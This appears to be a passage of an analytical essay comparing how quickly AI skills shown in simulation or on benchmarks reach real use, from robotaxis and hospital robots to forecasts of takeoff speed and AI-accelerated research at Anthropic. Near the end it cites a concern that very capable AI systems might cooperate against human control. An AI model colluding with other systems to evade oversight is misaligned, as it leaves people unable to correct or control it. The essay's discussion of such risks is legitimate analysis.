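| Driverless trucks | October 2016, beer delivery | The same trip | May 2025, Dallas to Houston | Between 8 and 9 years |
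| Driverless taxis | November 2007, Urban Challenge | October 2015, Steve Mahan's ride | October 2020, Phoenix | 13 years |
| Shop agents | February 2025, Vending-Bench | Late 2025, few loss-making weeks | Experiments only | Nearly 2 years so far |
| Racing drones | 2023, Swift | 2023, wins over champions | None outside contests | 3 years so far |
| Matrix multiplication (AlphaTensor) | 2022 | 2022, faster on two chips | None reported | 4 years so far |
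| Learned indoor navigation | 2019, Habitat | 2019, one real room | None known | 7 years so far |
| Robot hand | 2018, turning a block | 2018, the same experiments | None | 8 years so far |

### How much the lags depend on the dates

The starting date is when a result first showed the main skill working, however artificial the setting. For coding agents, that is when the start-up Cognition reported that its agent Devin had fixed about 14% of a sample of real bugs from open-source software. DeepMind announced AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve after their results were already in use, so those two starting dates are guesses. Routine use begins when people outside the development team start to rely on the system, even if only a few do.

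Other ways of measuring the lags are just as defensible, and some give very different results. The taxi lag shrinks to five years if it starts with Mahan's ride in a Google car. It grows to almost nineteen if it starts with Stanford's desert win in 2005 and ends when Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco. Walking robots have a short lag only because the table measures it for the learned controller. Boston Dynamics built BigDog, a four-legged robot that could cross rough ground, in 2005 and put Spot on general sale in 2020. The lag for the machine itself is therefore fifteen years, longer than the table's figure for taxis.

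The median lag for the eight finished cases is about two and a half years, but that excludes the five unfinished ones. Across all thirteen, the median is somewhere between three and nine years, depending on how long those five take, so a forecast based only on finished cases will predict deployment too early.

### Which features go with a short lag

In six of the cases (sorting code, scheduling, matrix multiplication, proofs, Go and coding agents), a person or program can catch most errors before they do harm. Five of those six reached routine use within about three years. Of the other seven, only the walking robots came close. These six are also the only cases that run entirely in software, so we can't tell from these counts which of the two features matters. Comparing cases that are alike in most other ways is more informative.

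A complete simulator is neither necessary nor sufficient for real-world use. AlphaTensor had one, but its best-known algorithm went unused because it worked only in a kind of arithmetic that most software doesn't need. ANYmal crossed mud even though its simulator had none. What a simulator leaves out seems to matter when it requires the robot to respond differently, as it often does for a robotic hand but seldom for a walking robot.

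Checking results helps during both training and use. During training, it provides the score that reinforcement learning needs, and nearly all the cases allow this, including the robot hand. During use, it lets someone reject a bad result. Far fewer cases allow that kind of check, which works for an agent's code but not for a taxi ride.

The harm an error can do mainly affects when real trials can begin. Andon Labs and Anthropic had an agent running a real shop within two months of the simulated one, because the worst outcome was a bad purchase. The low stakes did not make the agent good at running the shop, and after nearly two years these businesses are still experiments.

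Where errors are expensive, customers may need far higher reliability than benchmarks report. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) considers a model that succeeded on half of one-hour tasks. Requiring 80% success, which raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1, cut the model's horizon from an hour to about 15 minutes. If the horizon keeps shrinking in proportion as the odds rise, requiring 99% success, or odds of 99:1, leaves a horizon of about 36 seconds. Ho warns that there is little good data at such high success rates. Such data is hard to collect because a test would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with fewer than 1% of them faulty, according to METR (2026). If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would score 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon.

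The amount of real data needed ranges from four minutes of motor recordings for ANYmal to about 20 million road miles before Waymo opened to the public. The speed-limit thesis predicts that cases needing a lot of real data will be slow, and Waymo was. But Waymo's miles accumulated slowly because the driving was dangerous and each car can drive only a limited distance in a day. Coding agents also learn from a huge amount of human work, but programmers had already put it online.

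Permits seem to matter less than people often assume, as Waymo's slow start in Arizona showed. In McKinsey's *Where to next?*, a survey of industry leaders, respondents ranked cost as the biggest obstacle to automated driving, with liability and regulation in the middle. They estimated a software investment of more than $3 billion for a city taxi or a truck that can drive a whole journey. Their cost estimates for driverless trucks had risen by 50% to 60% since 2023, while those for taxis had barely changed, probably because companies were already running taxis and knew what they cost.

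Skill learned in simulation should therefore transfer quickly when the details missing from the simulator don't change what the system should do, people can easily reject bad results, and the result fits into equipment and routines that customers already have. Only the third condition explains the difference between AlphaDev and AlphaTensor. It also helps explain the case of Swift, a racing drone with no obvious customer.

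Trucks fit the pattern poorly. Regular driverless freight began more than four years after driverless taxis, although developers had expected motorways to be easier than city streets. Shop agents also fit poorly. Their errors do little harm and they need hardly any new equipment, but customers behave differently once they know they can influence the agent. The simulator leaves this out, which is a serious omission but was easy to overlook in 2025.

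### METR's comparison across domains

The table mixes very different kinds of success, so a comparison on a single scale is useful. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* attempted one in 2025, using nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's driver-assistance system. METR used published scores rather than running new experiments. It estimated how long each task would take a person, then looked for the 50% time horizon that best explained the scores. Where a benchmark published only one overall score per model, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as it did on METR's own software tasks.

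Models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, competition mathematics and programming, and these were doubling every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate.

If one domain is behind another by a factor g and both double every d months, the delay between them is

delay = d × log₂ g

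With g at 50 and d at 4 months, the delay is about 23 months, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was roughly two years behind. A gap of this kind looks large at any given time but closes after a predictable delay. Later scores fit that fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, compared with a human score of about 72%.

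Driving was different because it improved more slowly. METR also measured it differently, using drivers' reports of how far their Teslas went between disengagements, the moments when the driver had to take over. It converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements come at a constant average rate, with a mean of k minutes between them, the chance of going t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). Setting that to one half gives

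t = k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

so a car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements has a 50% horizon of 69 minutes. By this measure, Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. Making a system a hundred times as reliable takes 6.6 doublings, which is eleven years at Tesla's rate and a little over two at a doubling time of four months.

Tesla drivers might use the system only where they expect it to work well, and a driver who takes over has not necessarily prevented a crash. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but lacked the data to measure it. The Tesla figure is therefore evidence about one company's approach and a poor guide to driverless cars in general. It is also the only figure in the comparison that comes from ordinary use instead of a benchmark, so METR can't tell whether differences from the other domains are due to driving itself or to measuring real use.

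METR expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, because benchmark tasks take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. METR did not know whether real work was harder only by a constant factor or whether AI was also improving at it more slowly. Under the formula above, a constant factor would mean a fixed delay, while slower improvement would mean a growing one, as there appears to be between METR's tasks and the work that OpenAI's researchers delegate.

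### Forecasts that were too slow

Car companies expected driverless services years too early, but recent forecasts of AI in general have mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, Todd himself and superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

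Some forecasts of AI progress were far too low or too late. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best model reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models settled one, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

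Todd's result depends partly on which forecasts one counts. Epoch AI looked at a survey of predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%, but the median for Cybench, a hacking benchmark, was 20 points too low. Ho expected OSWorld scores above 85% by then, which was too high. Longer-range forecasts have done worse. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers predictions from 2022, when superforecasters again underestimated language models' test scores by the most.

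One explanation for the two records is that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate practical effects. Open Philanthropy found roughly that pattern in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, where benchmark scores rose faster than predicted while computing, publication and, to a lesser extent, economic measures rose more slowly. Open Philanthropy cautioned that some of those other measures had little to do with AI progress. Todd's data only partly fit this explanation. Forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but they underestimated revenue, which comes from real customers. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

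Revenue could grow that quickly because customers already had computers and could try a chatbot without much risk, whereas robotaxi companies had to buy a car for every few dozen rides a day. That difference in how the product reaches people explains more of the contrast than a general tendency to exaggerate practical effects does.

It also matters who made the forecasts. The best-known car predictions came from companies, while many of Todd's came from people who had no product to sell. Company leaders were too optimistic in both cases, and by surprisingly similar proportions. Todd suggests that what AI leaders said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen, or one to three times as long. Sergey Brin's five-year forecast for self-driving cars took eight years to come true, and General Motors' two-year forecast took a little over four. Both are within Todd's range, although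 Musk's two-year forecast for full autonomy is far outside it. Being off by a factor of two matters much more for a five-year forecast than for a six-month one, because the delay is five years instead of six months.

Independent forecasts of driverless car adoption have not clearly been too fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the median expert on its panel expected driverless cars to go from 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024 to 20% by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12%. Reaching 20% would require the share to double about every twelve months. Waymo's rides have doubled every ten to thirteen months since January 2025, depending on which estimate of its current total is right, although they have grown more slowly since March.

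Industry leaders' predicted dates are still slipping, but more slowly than before. In McKinsey's latest survey, the expected date for large-scale robotaxi services had moved from 2029 to 2030 in about two years, a slippage rate r of around 0.5. In the previous round, r was at least 1 for several kinds of automated driving. Edwards (2026), in *GM's Mary Barra says 'I'm done making predictions'*, reports that the General Motors chief executive still sees fully autonomous driving arriving in 2028, despite the caution in that quote.

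### The problem of famous cases

These thirteen cases are not a random sample. AI's win at Go became famous because it surprised people, and self-driving cars are a favourite example partly because the forecasts were so far off. A technology that arrived roughly when its developers expected would rarely come up in this debate.

Which cases are studied can distort the measured lags in either direction. Suppose, hypothetically, that laboratories train a hundred robot skills in simulation. Twenty reach customers in two years, twenty in ten years, and sixty never do. Someone who studies only the skills that reached customers will find an average lag of six years and conclude that success in simulation always leads to a product eventually, when it usually doesn't. Someone who studies only the products that made headlines for being late will find a lag of ten years and miss the twenty that arrived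 in two.

Benchmarks have a similar problem. METR thinks it is plausible that researchers build them for domains that are about to see progress, since a test on which every model scores zero is not very useful. If so, the doubling times describe fields where AI was already beginning to succeed. METR had few examples of fields with very short horizons, so it could not tell whether such fields usually catch up or stall.

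A fairer sample would start from the simulated successes. Researchers could list every paper at one robotics conference that reported a skill learned in simulation, then check five and ten years later which of those skills anybody used. Until someone does this, the table is better for suggesting questions about a new technology than for calculating its chance of success.

### Applying the comparison to hospital robots

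Anyone forecasting when robots will work in hospitals should first separate the jobs, because carrying a blood sample, preparing surgical tools and lifting a patient have little in common.

Hospitals in the United States were using a delivery robot called HelpMate by the early 1990s, long before anyone trained such machines with reinforcement learning. *В стационарах используют роботов на всех этапах оказания медпомощи* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета, cites city officials' figures that six delivery robots in two Moscow hospitals covered more than 2,000 kilometres in about four months and freed nearly 3,000 hours of staff time. That is about an hour and a half per kilometre. A person walks a kilometre in about a quarter of an hour, so most of the claimed saving must come from something other than walking, such as waiting and handing things over.

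NVIDIA, which sells simulation software, describes a newer example in *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. Foxconn trained its nursing robot Nurabot in digital copies of hospitals, and the robot now delivers medication and specimens on wards. Simulation may well make such robots cheaper to install in a new building. But delivery robots have existed for more than thirty years, and a deployment of six is still newsworthy. To predict how fast their use will grow, a forecaster should therefore look more at prices, lifts and doors than at navigation scores.

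Preparing surgical tools is closer to the robot hand. NVIDIA's *Using Simulation to Build Robotic Systems for Hospital Automation* describes a humanoid that the company PeritasAI is training for this work at an AdventHealth hospital. As in a warehouse, the tools are rigid and the robot can stay at one station. A nurse can also check each tray before anyone uses it, so even an imperfect robot would be useful if checking takes much less time than preparing the tray. But a speck of contamination the robot missed would be hard to see, so a forecaster needs to know which steps the staff can check. If they can check most of them, paid use within five years of a convincing demonstration seems a reasonable forecast. Otherwise, the robot hand, which went eight years without becoming a product, is a better guide.

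Lifting patients most resembles driving, because an error can injure someone before anyone can correct it. NVIDIA lists simulating human bodies accurately among the field's unsolved problems, along with transfer to real machines and a shortage of robot data. A robot must also respond differently each time a frail patient twists or grabs a rail, so ANYmal's success with mud is little evidence that robots can lift patients safely.

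The formula for driverless miles gives a rough estimate of the testing time. A hospital group would need about three million lifts without a serious injury to show with 95% confidence that a robot seriously injures fewer than one patient per million lifts. At 20 lifts a day each, ten robots would take 41 years and a thousand would take five months. No hospital would buy a thousand before seeing the evidence, so the early robots would need staff beside them, just as Waymo's cars had safety drivers. A forecaster might therefore allow ten years or more between the first good demonstration and unsupervised use, and shorten that if the number of lifts between staff interventions starts doubling every few months.

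## What this means for arguments about takeoff speed

Takeoff is the period between when AI can do a modest share of human work and when it can do all of it, and perhaps much more. Forecasters often estimate its length from benchmark trends, so they have to decide how to treat the gap between benchmarks and real work. Whether the slow arrival of driverless taxis and hospital robots is evidence for a slow takeoff depends on whether takeoff means growth in AI's capabilities or in its effects on the world.

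### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson distinguished capability takeoff, which is how fast AI abilities grow as they approach and pass human level, from impact takeoff, which is how fast AI's effects on the world grow over the same period. One possible measure of impact takeoff is how many years annual economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. Davidson points out that growth is easy to measure but could stay low during an explosion in capabilities if other bottlenecks held back the effects.

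He therefore used a measure of capability that runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. Hospital paperwork that meets this definition counts as automatable even if the hospital takes ten years to automate it.

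Davidson estimated the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" needed to train the more capable AI, meaning software quality multiplied by computing power per dollar and by dollars spent. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. Without help from AI, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, so takeoff would last eight years. Modeling human investment more carefully raised this to 12 years, and letting AI automate part of the research and the wider economy cut it to five. After he varied the uncertain inputs, the median was about three years. His own 80% range ran from about four months to 20 years.

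The fall from 12 years to five shows that the two takeoffs are connected. AI has to be in use, at least in AI and chip companies, before it can speed up its own development. Davidson's model left out the delay between developing a system and deploying it, and he adjusted for this only by eye.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster takeoff, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

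Their group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally chose the time horizon such an AI would need, then extended METR's trend until it reached that horizon.

Both steps leave room for judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, partly because METR had published new data. He had also reduced the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that second change alone brings the date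 forward by about six months, though he did not base it on a measurement.

By August the group was openly dissatisfied with the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at the milestone, and u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

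T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo put u at 2, U at 20 and d at five months, which gives 21 months and a date of May 2028. Estimates based on time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging.

Estimates of uplift come from real work, so this method avoids the gap between benchmarks and jobs, but the estimates are poor. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at a factor of 4, while METR's trial with software developers found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 makes the forecast date a year later. The group's overall forecasts still differed widely in August, with medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

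In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted. By July they had raised this estimate to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff they had placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

### A gap in level and a gap in rate

A simple calculation shows how much the gap between benchmarks and real work could matter to dates like these. It is only an illustration, because nobody knows which horizon would change the world. Suppose the target is 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. If the horizon is now h and doubles every d months, it reaches a target H after

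T = d × log₂(H / h)

The best public models had a horizon of 27 hours on METR's tasks in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months. Naam's comparison put real work inside AI companies 33 times behind, and Tesla's driver-assistance system doubled its horizon about every 20 months. Combining these figures gives four forecasts:

| Assumption | Doublings needed | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
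| Real work matches METR's tasks | 6.2 | 22 months | Autumn 2028 |
| Real work is 33 times behind but improves as fast | 11.3 | 40 months | Spring 2030 |
| Real work starts level but doubles every 20 months | 6.2 | 10 years | 2037 |
| Real work is 33 times behind and doubles every 20 months | 11.3 | Nearly 19 years | 2045 |

A constant 33-fold gap between simulated and real-world performance adds 18 months to a forecast, whatever the target. That correction is useful, but a government preparing for 2028 would do much the same things if the date were 2030. A slower growth rate multiplies the whole wait. If real-world performance grows a fifth as fast, a two-year forecast becomes a ten-year one. The growth rate is therefore far more informative than the size of the gap, which critics of benchmark forecasts usually emphasise.

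The 33-fold figure is for 80% success, whereas METR's 27 hours is for 50%. Using the 12-fold gap estimated earlier for 50% success adds 13 months instead of 18. OpenAI's records probably give a better forecast than any row of the table. They imply a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in about four years. This is slower than METR's trend but much faster than Tesla's, although the forecast relies on two data points seven months apart.

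The doubling time might also change. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the climb from 27 hours would take 17 months, and the 33-fold gap would add only eight months. The horizon would become infinite after three years, which helps explain why forecasters who disagree about the doubling time get such different dates. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January update, instead forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing spending and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. Returning to the old seven-month doubling time would stretch the 22 months to 43. METR's November figures did not yet show a slowdown.

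### Why AI research may not resemble driving

People who expect a fast takeoff can reasonably answer the example of self-driving cars by pointing out that AI research is largely digital. A failed experiment wastes money but doesn't injure anybody, and the company that builds an AI researcher is also its first user. These conditions are closer to those of AlphaEvolve, which improved the scheduling of Google's data centres, than to those of a taxi service. A company could therefore automate much of its research before AI changed cars, clinics or factories.

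In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra worried most about a future in which AI companies earn just enough from products to keep going and apply their best systems to AI and chip research. They might not bother to make a good personal assistant, because one would be much easier to build after that research. People outside the companies would see few effects until a very capable system arrived. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he expected much of the learning to require deployment, but he supported rules that would reveal it if it happened.

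### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether such a feedback loop has begun comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

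Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

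METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which a sceptic would want to examine. METR took no payment and disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic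 during the period. Both facts make its judgement more credible, but readers still have to take the 80% figure on trust.

The public record alone is less persuasive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and no other change in the pace of progress. The steady acceleration becomes visible when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

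Even if the estimate is correct, it is about benchmark scores, and METR describes their link to broader real-world ability as uncertain. Anthropic's models are also already close to the top of many of the tests. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Google found no significant speedup in its AI research process as a whole.

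In a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What a doubling would imply

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

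Let s be the growth rate of effective compute that comes from better software, and c the growth rate that comes from more computing power. Total progress is s + c. To double it while c stays the same, software has to improve at a rate of

2(s + c) − c = 2s + c

If software and computing used to contribute equally, that is three times the old rate. If software contributed twice as much as computing, it is 2.5 times. Cotra allows for two to three times.

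Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Making research two to three times as fast with the same computing power therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because discoveries get harder as the easier ones are used up. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure, but developers in METR's trial badly misjudged theirs.

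Cotra presents the tenfold figure as a reason for alarm. The figure also shows how strongly other inputs limit progress, because researchers working ten times as fast would only have doubled the overall pace.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group calculates that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the group's most bullish forecast put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. If nobody deliberately slows development, all the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able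 to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They tried several methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but the biggest reason for the revision was METR's assessment, and its lower estimate would have moved them much less. If progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has sped it up by a factor of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so 1.3 would have surprised him very little.

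### Patel's inference from mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that AI research will follow the course of mathematics. In 2024 AI could barely solve school competition problems, and by the autumn of 2026 a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

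Patel thinks solving the kind of problem AI is good at is even more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand ideas as well as prove conjectures, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe produces a better model. His example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Researchers had identified its main ingredient, a mechanism called attention, before the design appeared in 2017. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have combined the pieces two years earlier. An AI that tried every promising combination might find many such missed opportunities.

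One objection is that somebody has to decide what to measure. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that AI research already has good measures. A company can test how well a language model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel adds that improvements in learning methods tend to help with other tasks too. Researchers designed the transformer for translation and first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and both proved useful for much more.

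The best argument for expecting progress in simulated domains to reach the rest of the economy is that the learning method transfers, even if a particular skill does not. Researchers adapted AlphaZero's procedure for proofs and sorting code, but each new use needed its own environment and score. Those scores may be harder to design than Patel acknowledges, since METR's researchers found none of the models' test designs useful.

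Patel concedes that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 cannot do his video editing. His forecast depends on narrow progress in AI research leading to broad progress elsewhere within about a year. The transfer experiments described earlier, which all used small models, give mixed support for that.

### Would automated research mainly raise benchmark scores?

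*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research, but argues that a data centre full of AI researchers would mostly produce models that do well on the tests available inside it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Reed starts from the observation that AI gets good at whatever it can practise. Coding progressed quickly because the internet contains actual programs, whereas for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. He compares training on those to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. An AI that learns more from each example still won't get better at a job if it has no examples of the work.

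A company could try to simulate the missing practice, but its AI researchers would not know whether the simulation was right. Reed also borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that people reveal what they want when they choose among real products, so some of the information does not exist until the product is on sale. As a small example, the first Vending-Bench had no customers who haggled.

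Reed's argument is stronger against AI mastering every field than against a fast takeoff in AI research, because he treats code as the exception and AI research consists largely of code. He also wrote it in May, before most of the year's results in mathematics. His argument is weakest on continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. A new employee can learn an office's routines without a million examples. If AI researchers found a method that learned as efficiently, a model could enter a business knowing little about it and catch up in weeks. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But the robot ANYmal learned to recover from surprises by training only on varied simulated ground, so sufficiently varied simulation might partly substitute for real problems.

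### Erdil's longer timeline

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback loop will be strong enough. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10% to 20%. This is a loop in which AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of computers, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts the chance above 50%.

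A small model shows what they disagree about. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the quality of the software doubles how much research the same computers can do. Suppose also that each doubling of the total research done so far improves the software by r doublings. Each doubling of research then takes

2^(1 − r)

times as long as the last. If r is 1.5, each takes 71% as long and progress explodes. If r is 0.7, each takes 23% longer and the loop slows down.

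Suppose that experiments matter as much as labour, as in Cotra's calculation, and the computing available for them stays fixed. The exponent becomes 1 − r/2. With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so the explosion does not happen. Better software might also reduce the computing each experiment needs, which would lessen the slowdown. The current speed-up does not show whether an explosion will follow, because a loop can accelerate for a year and then run out of easy discoveries or computing power.

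Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Yet his median date for full automation of work is 2040, 13 years later. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once AI has automated its own research.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, writing in the same month, took the prospect of automated AI research seriously but did not assume that it would lead to superintelligence. Their main argument, that people and organisations change slowly, is about impact takeoff. METR's assessment does little to weaken it, because Anthropic could double its pace of research without hospitals changing at all. The argument is weaker for products that people can simply open and use. The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue that Todd describes shows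 that some adoption has been fast despite slow institutions.

### Physical bottlenecks and robots that build robots

Some delays would remain even if every organisation wanted to move quickly. Researchers running a cancer trial have to wait to see whether patients survive. If an AI designed a better battery in an afternoon, someone would still have to build the factory, which needs land, machines and electricity. AI research depends on chips, so a shortage of chip factories could slow capability takeoff as well as impact takeoff.

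A common reply is that robots could build more robots and the factories that make them. A population that reproduces itself grows exponentially, so its starting size matters less than its doubling time. Going from one million robots to one billion takes ten doublings, which would be ten years if robots and their factories doubled every year, and two and a half if they doubled every three months. The time it takes to raise and train people has long been one of the limits on economic growth, and a workforce that could copy itself within months would remove that limit.

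Waymo shows that a fleet of machines can grow quickly from a small base. If the 4,488 vehicles in its November recall are roughly its whole fleet, the fleet has doubled about every eight months since January 2025. But Waymo buys its cars from an industry that already makes millions a year. If robot production outgrew existing factories, it would also need new mines, power stations and chip plants, and whichever of these was slowest to build would limit how fast production could grow.

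Robots would also have to be able to do the work, and the record of robot hands is discouraging. Even the car-plant jobs that Hyundai plans to give Atlas by 2030 cover only a small part of the work of building a robot. For a while, AI could get round this by planning factories and talking human workers through unfamiliar steps, which would speed up construction without requiring more dexterous robots. But hiring and organising those workers would bring back some of the delays that automation was supposed to remove.

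The argument therefore shows that physical growth could become very fast at some point after robots can do most factory work, but not when. Robots could reach that point soon if AI research produces systems that learn a new movement from a handful of examples, and Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap would then matter much less. If robots still need thousands of hours of demonstrations for each kind of work, impact takeoff could lag years behind capability takeoff.

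### The first use and the last adopter

Cotra thinks evidence about slow deployment is often about how long AI will take to replace every last job. That takes a long time because it has to wait for the most conservative adopters, in fields such as medicine and law. She is worried instead about where the first explosive consequences could occur, and harmful uses in particular don't require a regulator's approval or customers' trust.

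The difference is easy to see with numbers. Suppose that 1,000 groups could misuse an AI system, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Suppose 1,000 hospitals could adopt the same system, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so by some date. The chance that all of them will have adopted it by then is practically zero. But a technology can be dangerous many years before it is fully deployed. For example, an attack on a cryptographic scheme, like the one on HAWK, doesn't need anyone to adopt it.

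Narayanan answered by asking for specific cases. In April 2025 he thought cybersecurity was in fairly good shape, because defenders can also use AI to search for weaknesses. He was much more worried about pandemics, but said the world was badly prepared for them even without AI and it was unclear how much AI added to the risk. Cotra asked what he would do if a trial showed that AI could guide high-school students through making smallpox. He preferred to tighten other controls first, such as screening orders for the necessary materials and checking who places them. He could accept some form of pause if the evidence was strong and freely downloadable models were well behind the best ones.

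Narayanan also expects warnings. If weak systems spread first, people can build defences against small harms before larger ones become possible. Cotra was less sure, because very capable systems might cooperate with each other against human control, and people could not then rely on AI defenders. Narayanan agreed that his view assumed early warning, and said that if none came, the most likely reason would be too little of the right measurement. METR's work at Anthropic is this kind of measurement, but the public cannot see most of the evidence that mattered.

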